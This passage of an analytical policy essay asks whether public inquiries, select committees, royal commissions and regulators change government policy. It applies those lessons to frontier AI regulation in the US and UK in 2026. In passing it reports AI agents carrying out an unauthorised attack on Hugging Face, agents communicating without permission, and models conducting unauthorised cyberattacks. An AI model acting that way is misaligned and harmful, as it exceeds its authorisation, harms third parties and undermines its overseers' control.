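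To stay unanimous, the ten-member commission decided not to blame individuals, so its report did not identify which officials had failed. Congress also weakened the commission's main proposal by giving the intelligence director much less power over budgets and staff than the commission had wanted, after the Defense Department complained that a strong director might neglect military operations.

On 5 December 2005 the former commissioners graded progress on all 41 of their recommendations in the 9/11 Public Discourse Project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005). Most of the grades were mediocre or worse. The intelligence agencies were still not cooperating properly, and Congress had not improved its oversight of them. Hart-Rudman had made a similar complaint about Congress in 2001, and little came of it. Congress had been willing to reorganise agencies but not its own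 committees, and more than a decade later over 100 committees and subcommittees still claimed some authority over the Department of Homeland Security.

The report card is also a reason to read Tama's scores with care. His interviewees rated the 9/11 Commission highest of any panel for its effect on policy, yet a year after the law passed, the commission's own members gave the government poor marks for carrying out their advice. Both judgements can be right, because a commission can have a large effect on policy even when the government leaves much of its advice undone.

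### The January 6 commission that never began

After a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Tama applied his findings to the attack in an article for Good Authority. He argued that a commission was more likely to have an effect because there were so many questions about what had gone wrong. He advised choosing members of stature from both parties who no longer held office. He also noted that no single congressional committee had authority over all of policing, homeland security, social media and criminal accountability. By then, House leaders of both parties had raised the idea of a commission.

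In May 2021 the House passed a bill for a ten-member commission modelled on the 9/11 Commission. Thirty-five Republicans voted for it, although their leader, Kevin McCarthy, had come out against it. In the Senate, 54 members voted to take up the bill and 35 voted against, short of the 60 votes needed.

Tama recommends commissions as a way around party conflict, but that conflict can also stop Congress from creating one, because the 60-vote Senate rule that blocks reforms can block the inquiry too. A president can avoid that vote by appointing a commission directly, but such a commission usually lacks subpoena power.

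The episode also suggests that the size of a shock matters less than whom it implicates. The failures before 11 September 2001 had built up under presidents of both parties, so neither party could expect an inquiry to embarrass only its opponents. An inquiry into 6 January was bound to examine the conduct of one party's leader. Glenn Hastedt, writing in Holsti and colleagues, makes a related point about the Iraq Study Group of 2006, whose main proposals Bush rejected. He argues that Tama should not treat the war in Iraq as the same kind of crisis as the terrorist attacks, because the attacks united Americans and the war divided them.

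Tama's data cannot show how often senators block a commission before it exists, because he studied only commissions that reported. His finding therefore applies to commissions that politicians have already agreed to create, and that agreement may itself be a sign that some compromise is possible.

### Baird's case for an AI commission

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (23 October 2026), Zoë Baird called on Congress to create a bipartisan commission on AI and give it six months to produce a first report. Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress and a former adviser to the commerce secretary in the Biden administration. She wants some measures at once, including government safety reviews and independent reviewers placed inside AI companies. The commission would work out longer-term rules in time for the new Congress to take them up in the spring.

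She sets it four questions:

- What should the federal government's role be, and what capabilities must it build?
- What are the responsibilities of companies that develop or deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

The members would include leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security. They would also include former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public interest groups and businesses, including AI developers.

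Baird compares the present with the end of the Cold War and the aftermath of 11 September, when the government's existing machinery no longer fitted the threats. The Cold War example does not help her much, because the Aspin-Brown Commission, her precedent, scored below average in Tama's study, and even Johnson's defence of it rests on gradual changes inside agencies. Her example from 2002 is more relevant. The Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a private task force that took six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence. By her account, agencies began to use the plan well before the 9/11 Commission reported. But the task force was quick partly because it didn't have to wait for Congress to create it.

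Her main evidence that the moment has come is that the people building AI are warning of catastrophe and asking for regulation. She is right that this is unusual for an industry. But the Hart-Rudman commission also gave a credible warning in January 2001, and the lesson of that case is that warnings rarely overcome inertia on their own.

The better candidate for a shock is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It gives an inquiry a specific failure to examine, and neither party has an obvious reason to fear the findings, so it avoids the problem that defeated the January 6 commission. But the attack killed nobody, and most voters would not have felt its effects. It also has no equivalent of the 9/11 families, who could publicly shame individual senators.

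Nor does Congress clearly lack a plan, since three major frontier AI bills are already before it. In Tama's account, a commission works when the pressure to act is strong and politicians cannot agree on a remedy. In late 2026, Congress has draft remedies but seems to lack the pressure to pass them. The incidents so far look like enough of a shock to justify an investigation, but probably not enough to get a general law through the Senate.

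Baird's design also departs from what has worked best. She would include serving congressional leaders, as Simpson-Bowles did, and company representatives with a stake in the result. They might bring allies in Congress and useful expertise, but they would make a unanimous report on enforcement harder to reach. The four questions are also very broad. The 9/11 Commission succeeded with a broad mandate, but that was unusual, and it had far more public pressure behind it. The six-month timeline is optimistic too, because the six months would start only after Congress had passed a law and party leaders had chosen the members.

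Tama's evidence would favour a smaller, quicker panel that the president appoints to establish how the July attack happened and what would prevent another. The panel would need a president who wanted the answer, and either the companies' cooperation or subpoena power from Congress.

There is a further argument for the commission that Baird does not make. Erik Dahl, another of the book's reviewers, notes that crises tend to produce reform when a proposal is already on the agenda. A commission that reported in 2027 might change nothing that year, yet leave Congress with a plan to adopt after a worse incident, as Hart-Rudman did for homeland security. Agenda commissions occasionally achieve more than that. Congress enacted 25 recommendations from a recent one on cybersecurity, but Tama's findings make it unwise to count on such results. A plan kept ready for the next disaster helps only after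 the disaster happens, and the people most worried about frontier AI fear one too large to learn from.

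## The view that scrutiny matters more than recommendations

The sceptics and Tama disagree about how often inquiries work, but both mostly judge an inquiry by what governments do with its report. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, who worked at University College London's Constitution Unit, think this standard misses much of what Britain's select committees achieve. For *Selective Influence* (2011) they studied seven departmental committees from 1997 to 2010 and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. They found that ministers accepted around 40% of the committees' recommendations. But they concluded that committees may have most of their influence by "generating fear" in government, according to the Nuffield Foundation (2011), which funded the study.

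If they are right, an inquiry could improve policy without getting a single recommendation adopted, and could start doing so before it published anything.

### Seven kinds of influence

Russell and Benton identify seven kinds of influence besides getting recommendations adopted:

- Committees contribute to wider debate. In 2005 the government wanted to ban smoking in most enclosed public places in England but exempt some pubs and clubs. The Health Committee attacked the exemptions, and MPs voted for a full ban a few months later. Benton gives this as a case in which a committee tipped the debate.
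- They draw evidence together. A minister's office can read in one report what companies, academics and campaigners would otherwise tell it separately, and so can the minister's opponents.
- They spotlight neglected issues, which can change a minister's priorities. A minister who has to answer questions on a subject will at least have to read up on it.
- They act as brokers. When one team has to explain its work in public, other departments find out what it is doing, and sometimes so do colleagues in the same department.
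- They hold ministers and officials to account by making them give reasons for their decisions.
- They expose mistakes and misconduct. Amber Rudd's resignation in 2018 is a later example.
- They generate fear. Officials ask themselves beforehand how a decision would look if a committee exposed it, and change the decision if they don't like the answer.

The first six usually leave some trace, such as a transcript or a newspaper story, but fear often leaves none, and Benton called this kind of influence "largely invisible". Suppose an official is choosing the chair of a public body and knows that a committee might ask how she handled a candidate's outside jobs. If she has no good answer, she can choose someone else, or set conditions and write down her reasons. Neither the committee nor anyone else outside the department can tell that anything changed.

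Fear of scrutiny influences officials only if they think a committee might look at their decision and could find out what happened. This is one reason to prefer regular scrutiny to occasional drama. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny*, which drew on more than forty interviews about the 2010–15 parliament, urged committees to value predictable scrutiny and "pester power". It also found that an inquiry's process, as well as its report, can affect government. Russell and Benton found that persistent committees had more influence, and warned that committees seeking media attention can slip into "ambulance chasing".

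Fear of scrutiny does not always improve decisions, though. An official who expects hostile questions may pick the option that is easiest to defend, or stop putting awkward advice in writing.

### What the interviews can prove

Interviews are probably the best way to discover this kind of influence, because only the people who changed their minds know that they did. Officials' accounts deserve some weight because, as the Institute for Government points out, government has little to gain from an evaluation that credits parliamentary committees with its improvements. MPs and committee staff do gain from that credit, so their accounts of their own influence deserve less weight.

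But interviews with 50 people can show only that officials sometimes think this way, not how often fear changes a decision or by how much. An official may sincerely remember asking how something would look to a committee, even though she would have made the same choice anyway. She may also have been worrying about journalists or the courts. And officials may overstate how much they think about accountability, because it is flattering to do so.

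The theory is also hard to refute. If a committee's report changes nothing, a supporter can say that the committee had its influence earlier, in decisions nobody saw. That may be true, but a supporter could say the same about a committee that had no influence.

The study covers the years before MPs began electing committee chairs in 2010, so committees may be more formidable now. The Institute for Government says several clearly raised their public profile after 2010, but that it is less clear whether their effect on government also grew. Fear of scrutiny also varies by subject. Between 2010 and 2015, the Commons Justice Committee influenced penal policy mostly through inquiries into niche subjects or ones it took up early, and had less effect on the government's flagship reforms. Officials are freer to change a minor decision than one the prime minister has announced.

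### The banking royal commission in Australia

Australia's royal commission into banking and other financial services is a better test, because witnesses had to explain under oath why they had acted. Malcolm Turnbull's government had resisted holding it but agreed in November 2017, when some of its own MPs were ready to vote with the opposition. The only commissioner, former High Court judge Kenneth Hayne, held 68 days of public hearings and delivered his final report, with 76 recommendations, on 1 February 2019.

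One of the main scandals was "fees for no service", in which financial advisers charged clients every year for advice they never gave, often by deducting the money from their clients' investments. The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), already knew about this. It had announced an investigation in April 2015, and in October 2016 it published a report estimating that firms owed about 200,000 customers more than A$178 million. But Hayne's *Final Report* (2019) records that ASIC concentrated on getting customers their money back and took no enforcement action until just before his hearings on the subject.

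ASIC then moved quickly. On 6 April 2018 it announced that ANZ, one of the four largest banks, had given an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise that ASIC could ask a court to enforce. It announced a similar agreement with the Commonwealth Bank on 13 April. On 16 April a senior executive of the wealth manager AMP accepted in the witness box that it was obviously wrong for a firm to charge for services it had not provided.

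This was probably anticipatory influence, at least in part. After three years without enforcement, two agreements in the fortnight before a hearing are unlikely to be a coincidence. But ASIC must have been negotiating with the banks for some time, and the dates do not show how much the hearings sped things up. The agreements were also weak. The banks acknowledged only that ASIC's concerns were "reasonably held", which fell well short of admitting wrongdoing, and Hayne was unimpressed.

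The evidence about the firms is better. On 19 April the commission heard that Count Financial, a Commonwealth Bank business, had charged fees to clients who had died. Other firms then asked, apparently for the first time, whether they had done the same. National Australia Bank reported to regulators in May that it had. AMP reported the same month that it had kept insurance premiums from 3,124 customers after their deaths, and by September it had found 4,645 such customers. Paul Sainsbury, an AMP executive, testified that AMP began its search after hearing about the Commonwealth Bank's case.

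This is about as direct as evidence of scrutiny working can be. The commission had made no recommendations yet, and it had not asked about these firms' dead customers. The firms found thousands of cases because a competitor had been embarrassed in public, which AMP's own witness gave as the reason.

#### Which executives left

AMP's chief executive, Craig Meller, resigned within days of the April hearings. The commission had heard that AMP misled ASIC for almost a decade about the fees. ABC News' *AMP boss Craig Meller steps down, company apologises after scandals revealed* reported that he was the first senior executive to lose his job because of the commission. RNZ's *AMP chair Brenner resigns after Australian inquiry* (2018) reported that the chair, Catherine Brenner, resigned on 30 April. AMP also announced that its general counsel was leaving and cut directors' fees by 25% for eight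 months, according to InDaily's *Banks royal commission claims another AMP scalp* (2018).

NAB's chief executive, Andrew Thorburn, and chairman, Ken Henry, resigned in February 2019, after Hayne criticised the bank's leadership in the final report. The commission does not explain every departure. Euromoney's *NAB chairman and CEO quit in Royal Commission fallout* noted that the Commonwealth Bank's Ian Narev had left before the commission started, over problems the commission later examined. The heads of ANZ and Westpac kept their jobs at the time.

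ASIC publicly reported in October 2016 that AMP and three of the big banks had systemic problems with fees, and no chief executive resigned over it. The 2018 hearings were different partly because barristers questioned named executives in public. But the hearings also produced new and more damaging information, above all about AMP's dealings with ASIC, which the commission could obtain because it had compulsory powers. So Meller's departure is good evidence that public hearings backed by such powers have an effect, but weaker evidence that hearings do when witnesses can decline to attend.

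#### How ASIC changed before the law did

In his interim report of September 2018, Hayne wrote that ASIC seemed to begin each case of misconduct by asking how to settle it by agreement. He thought a regulator should never start there, because companies would come to see obeying the law as voluntary. ASIC accepted the criticism. In its written reply, it promised to bring more court cases against large institutions and to begin every enforcement decision by asking "why not litigate?"

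ASIC made this promise before Hayne had made his final recommendations and before Parliament had passed a bill to increase penalties, which was still in the Senate in December. Before the final report, ASIC's new deputy chair, Daniel Crennan, finished an internal review that recommended a separate Office of Enforcement, according to the law firm Allens. ASIC had also sued two NAB companies over advice fees in September 2018.

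When the final report came out, ASIC said Hayne's focus on its enforcement culture matched its own programme of change. Regulators often say such things after criticism, and James Shipton, who became chair in early 2018, might have changed the approach anyway. But ASIC adopted its new question in a written reply to a specific criticism in Hayne's interim report, which is stronger evidence of influence than timing alone.

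Hayne also gave ASIC a reason to keep its promise. He considered recommending a separate agency to take over decisions about when to sue for civil penalties, but gave ASIC time to prove that it could change. He wrote that governments should reconsider the new agency if ASIC did not change.

A table of recommendations would be misleading here. It would count Hayne's formal recommendation on ASIC's enforcement as a success for the report, although ASIC had accepted the main point months earlier.

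#### Which recommendations governments dropped

Hayne's advice on lending fared worse. He recommended that borrowers, rather than lenders, pay mortgage brokers. The first step would be a ban on trailing commissions, which lenders pay brokers for as long as a loan lasts. The government promised to ban them on new loans but dropped the plan in March 2019, five weeks after the report came out, following a campaign by brokers.

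He also advised Parliament not to change the law that requires lenders to check that a loan is not unsuitable for the borrower. In September 2020 the government announced that it would remove this duty from most lending, arguing that the economy needed credit during the pandemic. The Senate never passed the government's bill, so the law survived.

By then the hearings had been over for almost two years. Ministers no longer had reason to fear the commission, but brokers and banks could still lobby them. The change at ASIC did not last either. By the end of 2021, under another new chair, ASIC had stopped using the "why not litigate?" slogan. It had adopted the policy without a new law, so it could drop the policy without changing the law.

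Euromoney's *Australia Royal Commission* judged within days of the final report that the inquiry had brought down executives without promising lasting reform. That was too pessimistic about legislation, since Parliament later enacted a number of Hayne's proposals, including a duty on mortgage brokers to act in their customers' best interests. But it was a fair warning about the effects of the scrutiny itself, which faded fastest where no new law reinforced them.

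### The September 2026 letters

British committees have used the same kind of pressure on AI ministers. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new minister for AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents implied for the UK's safety framework, and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. She also asked what ministers had discussed with developers about containing their systems, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

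The other four questions concerned the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a role at the AI company Anthropic, and Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what specific assessment the government had made before agreeing that he could hold both positions. She wanted answers by 18 September and said she intended to publish them.

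The questions about ARIA show how fear can influence officials. If the government did not assess the conflict beforehand, it would be embarrassing to admit it. Whatever the answer, the official who handles the next such appointment will know that a committee may ask for the assessment. Officials have less to fear from the questions about OpenAI, because the failure was a company's. Those questions put pressure on the company only if the minister passes it on.

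Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but had published an article in The Times, which he enclosed. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and that he looked forward to meeting the committee in October.

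This was modest accountability. Within a week, Byrne got a written denial and a statement of the government's position, both now on the record. But the position was that ministers had ruled nothing out, which does not commit them to act. The reply gives Byrne's committee no evidence that its letter, or Onwurah's, had moved the government closer to legislation.

### Why the dates do not settle it

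The dates look impressive when listed together. The government made a written statement to Parliament (HCWS314) on Monday 7 September, the first working day after Onwurah's letter. The October announcement on incident reporting, one of the subjects she had raised, followed five weeks later, and the AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill came a week after that.

The first of these is the least convincing. Officials usually need more than a weekend to draft a ministerial statement and clear it with other departments, so they had probably started before the letter arrived. The amendment would have taken longer. The October announcement came late enough for the letter to have influenced it, but there are other good explanations. The July attack gave ministers and MPs the same reason to think about incident reporting, and METR had published its investigation in August. Narayan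 was also new to the job, and new ministers tend to review what they inherit.

Russell and Benton's theory makes the dates even less useful, because it is consistent with ministers acting either before or after a letter. Ministers who act afterwards may be responding to the letter, and those who act earlier may be anticipating it, since any AI minister could have guessed in August that a committee would ask about the attack. The order of events therefore cannot be evidence for the theory.

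The most helpful evidence would be the advice that officials gave Narayan in August and September, with dates. If a reporting duty first appeared among the options after 4 September, and officials cited the committee as a reason, the case for the committee's influence would be strong. Researchers could also interview the officials and ask open questions about why the policy changed, without mentioning committees first. Tama's account of the 2005 intelligence reforms is persuasive because it includes testimony from officials.

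New departmental committees often take weeks or months to form after an election, while the new ministers are already making decisions. If fear of committees matters much, officials should be less careful during that gap, for example in recording conflicts of interest. Other things also change after an election, so this would be a rough test, but it could still produce evidence against the theory.

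Hayne's commission suggests a more direct test for AI companies. A committee could ask other developers whether they searched their own logs for agents communicating without permission, when they decided to do so, and why. If a company began only after reading about OpenAI, exposure would have affected it as it affected AMP. If it began because it expected Parliament to ask, that would be evidence that fear of being questioned prompted the search. If it had always checked, neither exposure nor fear would explain the practice.

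The comparison with the banks is limited because the firms Hayne examined already had legal duties, and ASIC could already take them to court. Public embarrassment made ASIC use that power. Britain has no frontier AI regulator that a committee could embarrass into acting. A committee might push AISI to publish more of its findings, but AISI could not respond by taking AI companies to court.

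## The view that only a body with power to legislate or regulate will do

No British or American regulator has the kind of power over frontier AI companies that ASIC has over Australian banks. Many people who worry about the technology therefore think another inquiry would waste time, and they want a body that can write or enforce the law. Even the British committee that reported in November 2026 called for a regulator, and several US senators want a new committee of Congress.

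### Why another study might waste the moment

An advisory body is most useful when politicians don't know what their options are, and Congress has arguably passed that point. The senators behind the 2024 roadmap held nine forums with more than 150 experts (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*), then produced a 31-page list of recommendations for other senators to act on. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) noted that critics already found the roadmap vague and that a change of party control could make it obsolete, and Republicans won the Senate six months after its release.

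The House task force then spent most of a year on its own study. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for binding rules, complained in *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* that the resulting report used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. He thought two years of deliberation were enough.

Congress now has bills to vote on. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on theirs. Anyone who proposes a commission has to explain what it would find out that the bills' sponsors don't already know.

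The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) contrasts the research assistants of two years ago with models that write their own internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. An advisory body could explain such an attack afterwards, but it would lack the powers that would matter in an emergency, which are to make a company report the next attack, inspect its systems and order it to stop a training run.

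A commission can also do harm by giving legislators something easier to vote for than regulation, and even creating the commission can be slow. In March 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds planned a bill for a commission on federal AI policy (Rundle, 2026, *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban*). Seven months later, Baird was still asking Congress to create one.

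This argument is most convincing for powers that any safety regime would need, such as the power to require reports of serious incidents. Congress does not need another year of hearings to decide whether to require them. The argument is less convincing for technical standards, because experts still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe.

### Which of the proposed committees could write bills

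Several Democrats had proposed a select committee on AI by the time their party won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Unlike a British select committee, an American one can have authority over bills, depending on the resolution that creates it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence writes the annual bill that authorises the work of the intelligence agencies. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, created in 2023, can hold hearings but has no authority over bills.

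On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona made a more detailed proposal for a body with subpoena power, shared leadership and a duty to produce "actionable legislative recommendations" (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Committees that recommend legislation normally leave other committees to write the bills, so Gallego's version looks advisory, although it would be much better than a British committee at getting evidence.

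The proposal that drew the most attention came on 19 November, when Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader. He wanted the next leader to have a "day-one plan" for regulation, including outside evaluation of models and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. But he also argued that "meeting this moment requires more than just legislation" and suggested a select committee to complement the existing ones (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He did not say whether the new committee could send bills to the floor.

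House Democrats had begun preparing their own select committee with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. Subpoena power alone would not meet this standard, since a committee can have it without any authority over bills.

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan made the clearest demand for legislative power on 7 December. She called for a pause on developing the most advanced models and for a committee of both houses, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946 (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Later that day she wrote that the committee should have "full power to pass laws" (Slotkin, 2026). No committee can pass laws by itself. The atomic energy committee could send bills to the floor of each house, but both houses still had to pass them and the president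 had to sign them.

#### Whether a committee would speed things up

By 20 November Senate Democrats were debating the fastest way to set rules for AI, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A good reason to want a new committee is that responsibility for AI is split among the existing committees listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the consumer protection regulator, the federal standards institute and the main science funding agency, but it does not cover defence or intelligence.

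In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress argues that automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, is an urgent enough threat for Congress to act decisively. It prefers a committee drawn from both houses. That committee could settle differences between the House and Senate before a bill reached the floor, where the 2004 intelligence bill nearly died.

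Others would rather pass a bill first. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has been working on one with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. She told Semafor that "we need to act now and not wait". In the House, Ted Lieu promised his party's leader a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to the Miami Herald. A new committee would have to hire staff and choose members before it could catch up with this work.

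A select committee with power over AI bills might save time later, but it would have to take some of that power from Commerce and its House counterparts, whose chairs would resist because they guard their jurisdiction. Congress could set up an advisory select committee quickly because it would avoid that fight, but the committee would have to pass its ideas to the same chairs, which would probably add a step to the legislative process.

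Even strong formal powers don't guarantee a bill. In 2011 Congress created a joint select committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to cut the deficit. If a majority agreed on a plan, both houses had to vote on it, with no amendments and no Senate filibuster. The members could not agree, so there was no plan to vote on. The Simpson-Bowles commission, which had much weaker powers, had failed on the same subject a year earlier.

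A committee has an advantage over a regulator or a commission created by statute because each house can set up its own committee by resolution, without the president's signature. Senators can still filibuster such a resolution in their chamber. The advantage matters because Donald Trump opposed AI regulation as late as September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

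### Sunstein's proposal for a regulator

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations under Barack Obama. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, argues that the United States needs a standing agency for AI, much as it has one for nuclear safety. Despite its name, this commission would not be advisory. It would have power to:

- investigate companies and require regular reports from them
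- make binding rules, after the usual public consultation
- impose civil penalties, which companies could challenge in court
- issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats

Sunstein leaves open whether companies should need a licence and whether they should pay for the agency. He calls his notes preliminary and tentative.

He would prefer five members whom the president could not dismiss without good cause. But he thinks recent Supreme Court decisions probably rule that out, and suggests that a president might publicly promise to leave the members alone. Courts could not enforce that promise, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants binding power soon. The agency would probably answer to a president who has opposed regulating AI, and the president could appoint members who share that view and would not use the agency's powers.

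A regulator can need an inquiry to push it to act, even when it already has the legal power. ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, had authority to sue over fees for no service from the start, but hardly used it until the Hayne royal commission's hearings approached.

Sunstein also suggests that the new agency might report on the risks of AI within 90 days of its creation. The regulator would in effect begin with an inquiry of its own. Unlike an advisory commission, it could then act on the findings without waiting for a government response.

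### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Slotkin's model existed for three decades, so its record is a useful test. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created both the Joint Committee and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the nuclear weapons programme from the army. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to the floor, and it handled almost all legislation on atomic energy. The law also required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

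The same few people therefore saw the secrets, wrote the law and oversaw the agency that applied it. Their committee produced the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private companies to own reactors, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the industry's liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, most of which the government would pay. An AEC study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage.

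The committee sometimes pushed for safety. In 1956 the AEC allowed a company to start building an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo, despite doubts among its own safety advisers. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, objected strongly, and the 1957 act required those advisers to publish their reviews of proposed reactors.

But most members wanted nuclear power to grow, as the AEC and the reactor companies did. By the 1970s critics in Congress and the environmental movement thought the committee was too close to the industry it oversaw. They also had few other places to complain, because the committee had such wide authority over nuclear power. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, which had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among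 several committees.

This history supports the claim that a specialised committee with legislative power can produce law on a new technology, but it is poor evidence that the law will be strict. The features that made the committee effective also left it with few critics who knew enough to challenge it. An AI committee could face a similar conflict, since many members of Congress want safety rules and also want American companies to stay ahead of China. In his letter, Gallego asks his committee to study both.

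The committee's access to information would also be hard to reproduce. In 1946 the government owned almost all of the country's nuclear technology, so an agency could tell Congress what was happening. Private companies own today's frontier models, so a new joint committee would learn much less unless Congress also passed a statute requiring the companies to report.

### What legislators would still need from an inquiry

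Supporters of advisory inquiries can accept most of this and still answer that legislators rely on other people's work when they write laws. The Senate committee behind the 2004 intelligence reform always had the power to write such a bill, but it got much of its evidence and public support from the 9/11 Commission.

The evidence on AI is stronger for some questions than others. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* found empirical support for rapid progress towards automating AI research, but much less understanding of how far this will speed up AI and what dangers it might bring. The institute still favours some preparation now, partly because a later backlash could produce badly reasoned measures. An inquiry with access to AI companies could reduce the uncertainty about speed and dangers, which would help Congress decide how strict the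 rules should be.

Public support seems easier to find. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But voters can want guardrails without caring which bill passes or voting against a senator who blocks one, much as Australians worried about aged care but rarely voted on it. A public inquiry into a particular failure might turn this general wish into a specific demand.

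Legislative committees also fail to get well-supported bills passed into law. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which had sponsors from both parties and broad industry backing. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was left out, and its sponsors revived it in 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). If an uncontroversial bill on research and testing can stall after committee approval, a strict safety bill certainly can.

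### How the base closure commissions worked

Congress has found a way round this problem once. By the late 1980s the Defense Department had more military bases than it needed, but had not closed a major one for about a decade. Most members of Congress wanted the savings, and almost all of them would fight to protect a base in their own district. Congress tried a commission in 1988 and set out a fuller procedure in 1990, which it used in 1991, 1993, 1995 and, with some changes, 2005. A round worked like this:

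1. The Defense Department published a plan for the future size of the armed forces and the criteria for judging each base. Congress could reject the criteria.
2. The Secretary of Defense sent a list of proposed closures to an independent commission. Congress's auditors checked how the department had drawn it up.
3. The commissioners, whom the president chose after consulting congressional leaders, held public hearings and visited bases. They could change the list only where the secretary had departed substantially from the plan or the criteria.
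4. The president accepted or rejected the whole list. If he rejected it, the commission could revise it once, and if he rejected the revised list the round ended.
5. Congress then had 45 days to reject the whole list by a joint resolution. Members could not amend the list, and the president could veto the resolution, so opponents might need two-thirds of each house.
6. If Congress did not reject the list, the secretary had to begin the closures within two years and finish within six.

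The crucial change was that a closure list, unlike an ordinary bill, took effect unless majorities in Congress voted to stop it. Congress could also only vote on the list as a whole. A representative who was about to lose a base could vote against the list and tell voters so, but colleagues whose bases had survived had no reason to help. In 2005 the House refused to reject the list by 324 votes to 85. The five rounds closed more than 350 installations.

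The commissions were therefore advisory in that they only sent a list to the president. They were powerful because a law passed beforehand fixed what would follow from the list.

The procedure depended on some unusual conditions. Members of Congress broadly agreed that the country had too many bases but disagreed about which to close. The commission had published criteria to apply, and the Defense Department wanted to carry out its recommendations. The 2005 round cost about $35 billion, against an estimate of $21 billion, and Congress refused the Pentagon's later requests for another round.

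### Whether the design could work for AI safety rules

Two attempts to copy the procedure failed because politicians agreed in principle to bind themselves, then backed out before the process could start. The health care law of 2010 set up a board whose plans for cutting Medicare spending would take effect unless Congress stopped or replaced them. No president ever appointed any members, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. That same year Congress passed a law to set up a commission that would decide which veterans' hospitals to close or rebuild. In 2022 senators of both parties refused to confirm its members, and it never began work.

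An AI version might let an expert commission propose a package of rules on testing before release, incident reports and the containment of AI agents. The Commerce Department would have to issue the package unless Congress rejected it within a fixed time. Each package would avoid a Senate filibuster, and companies could not persuade a friendly senator to remove one rule at the last minute.

But members of Congress disagree about whether the government should regulate frontier AI at all, so a commission would have to do more than divide an agreed burden. If the procedure closely followed the original, the president could also veto each package. Congress could leave that step out, but it would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses, to create the procedure.

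Setting the criteria would also be difficult. Officials could compare bases by cost, location and military use, but there is no equally accepted way to measure how likely a model is to evade human control. If Congress left the commission to decide how much risk was acceptable, legislators would be voting without knowing how it would settle the most contested question, and companies would probably challenge the rules in court.

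The design looks more promising for updating a law than for passing one. Suppose Congress had passed a statute requiring developers to test their most capable models and report serious incidents. The details, such as which models count and which dangerous abilities to test for, would soon be out of date, and Congress might not return to the subject for years. An expert panel could propose changes every six or twelve months, and each set would take effect unless Congress rejected it. Congress would already have settled the main argument, as it had with base closures, but the procedure would do little to help it pass the first statute.

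## How many recommendations are carried out, and what the counts show

Researchers in Britain and Australia have tested the sceptics' expectation that governments ignore most of what inquiries recommend. Their main counts show that governments carried out between 37% and 64% of recommendations. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different kinds of inquiry, and partly because some gave credit for half-finished reforms. Governments adopted far fewer of the demanding proposals, which matters more for frontier AI than any average.

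Few studies count how many inquiry recommendations are carried out. According to the University of Queensland's *Do Public Inquiries Matter*, which describes an Australian research project, social scientists have mostly studied how inquiries are set up and run, rather than whether anyone acts on their advice.

### British select committees

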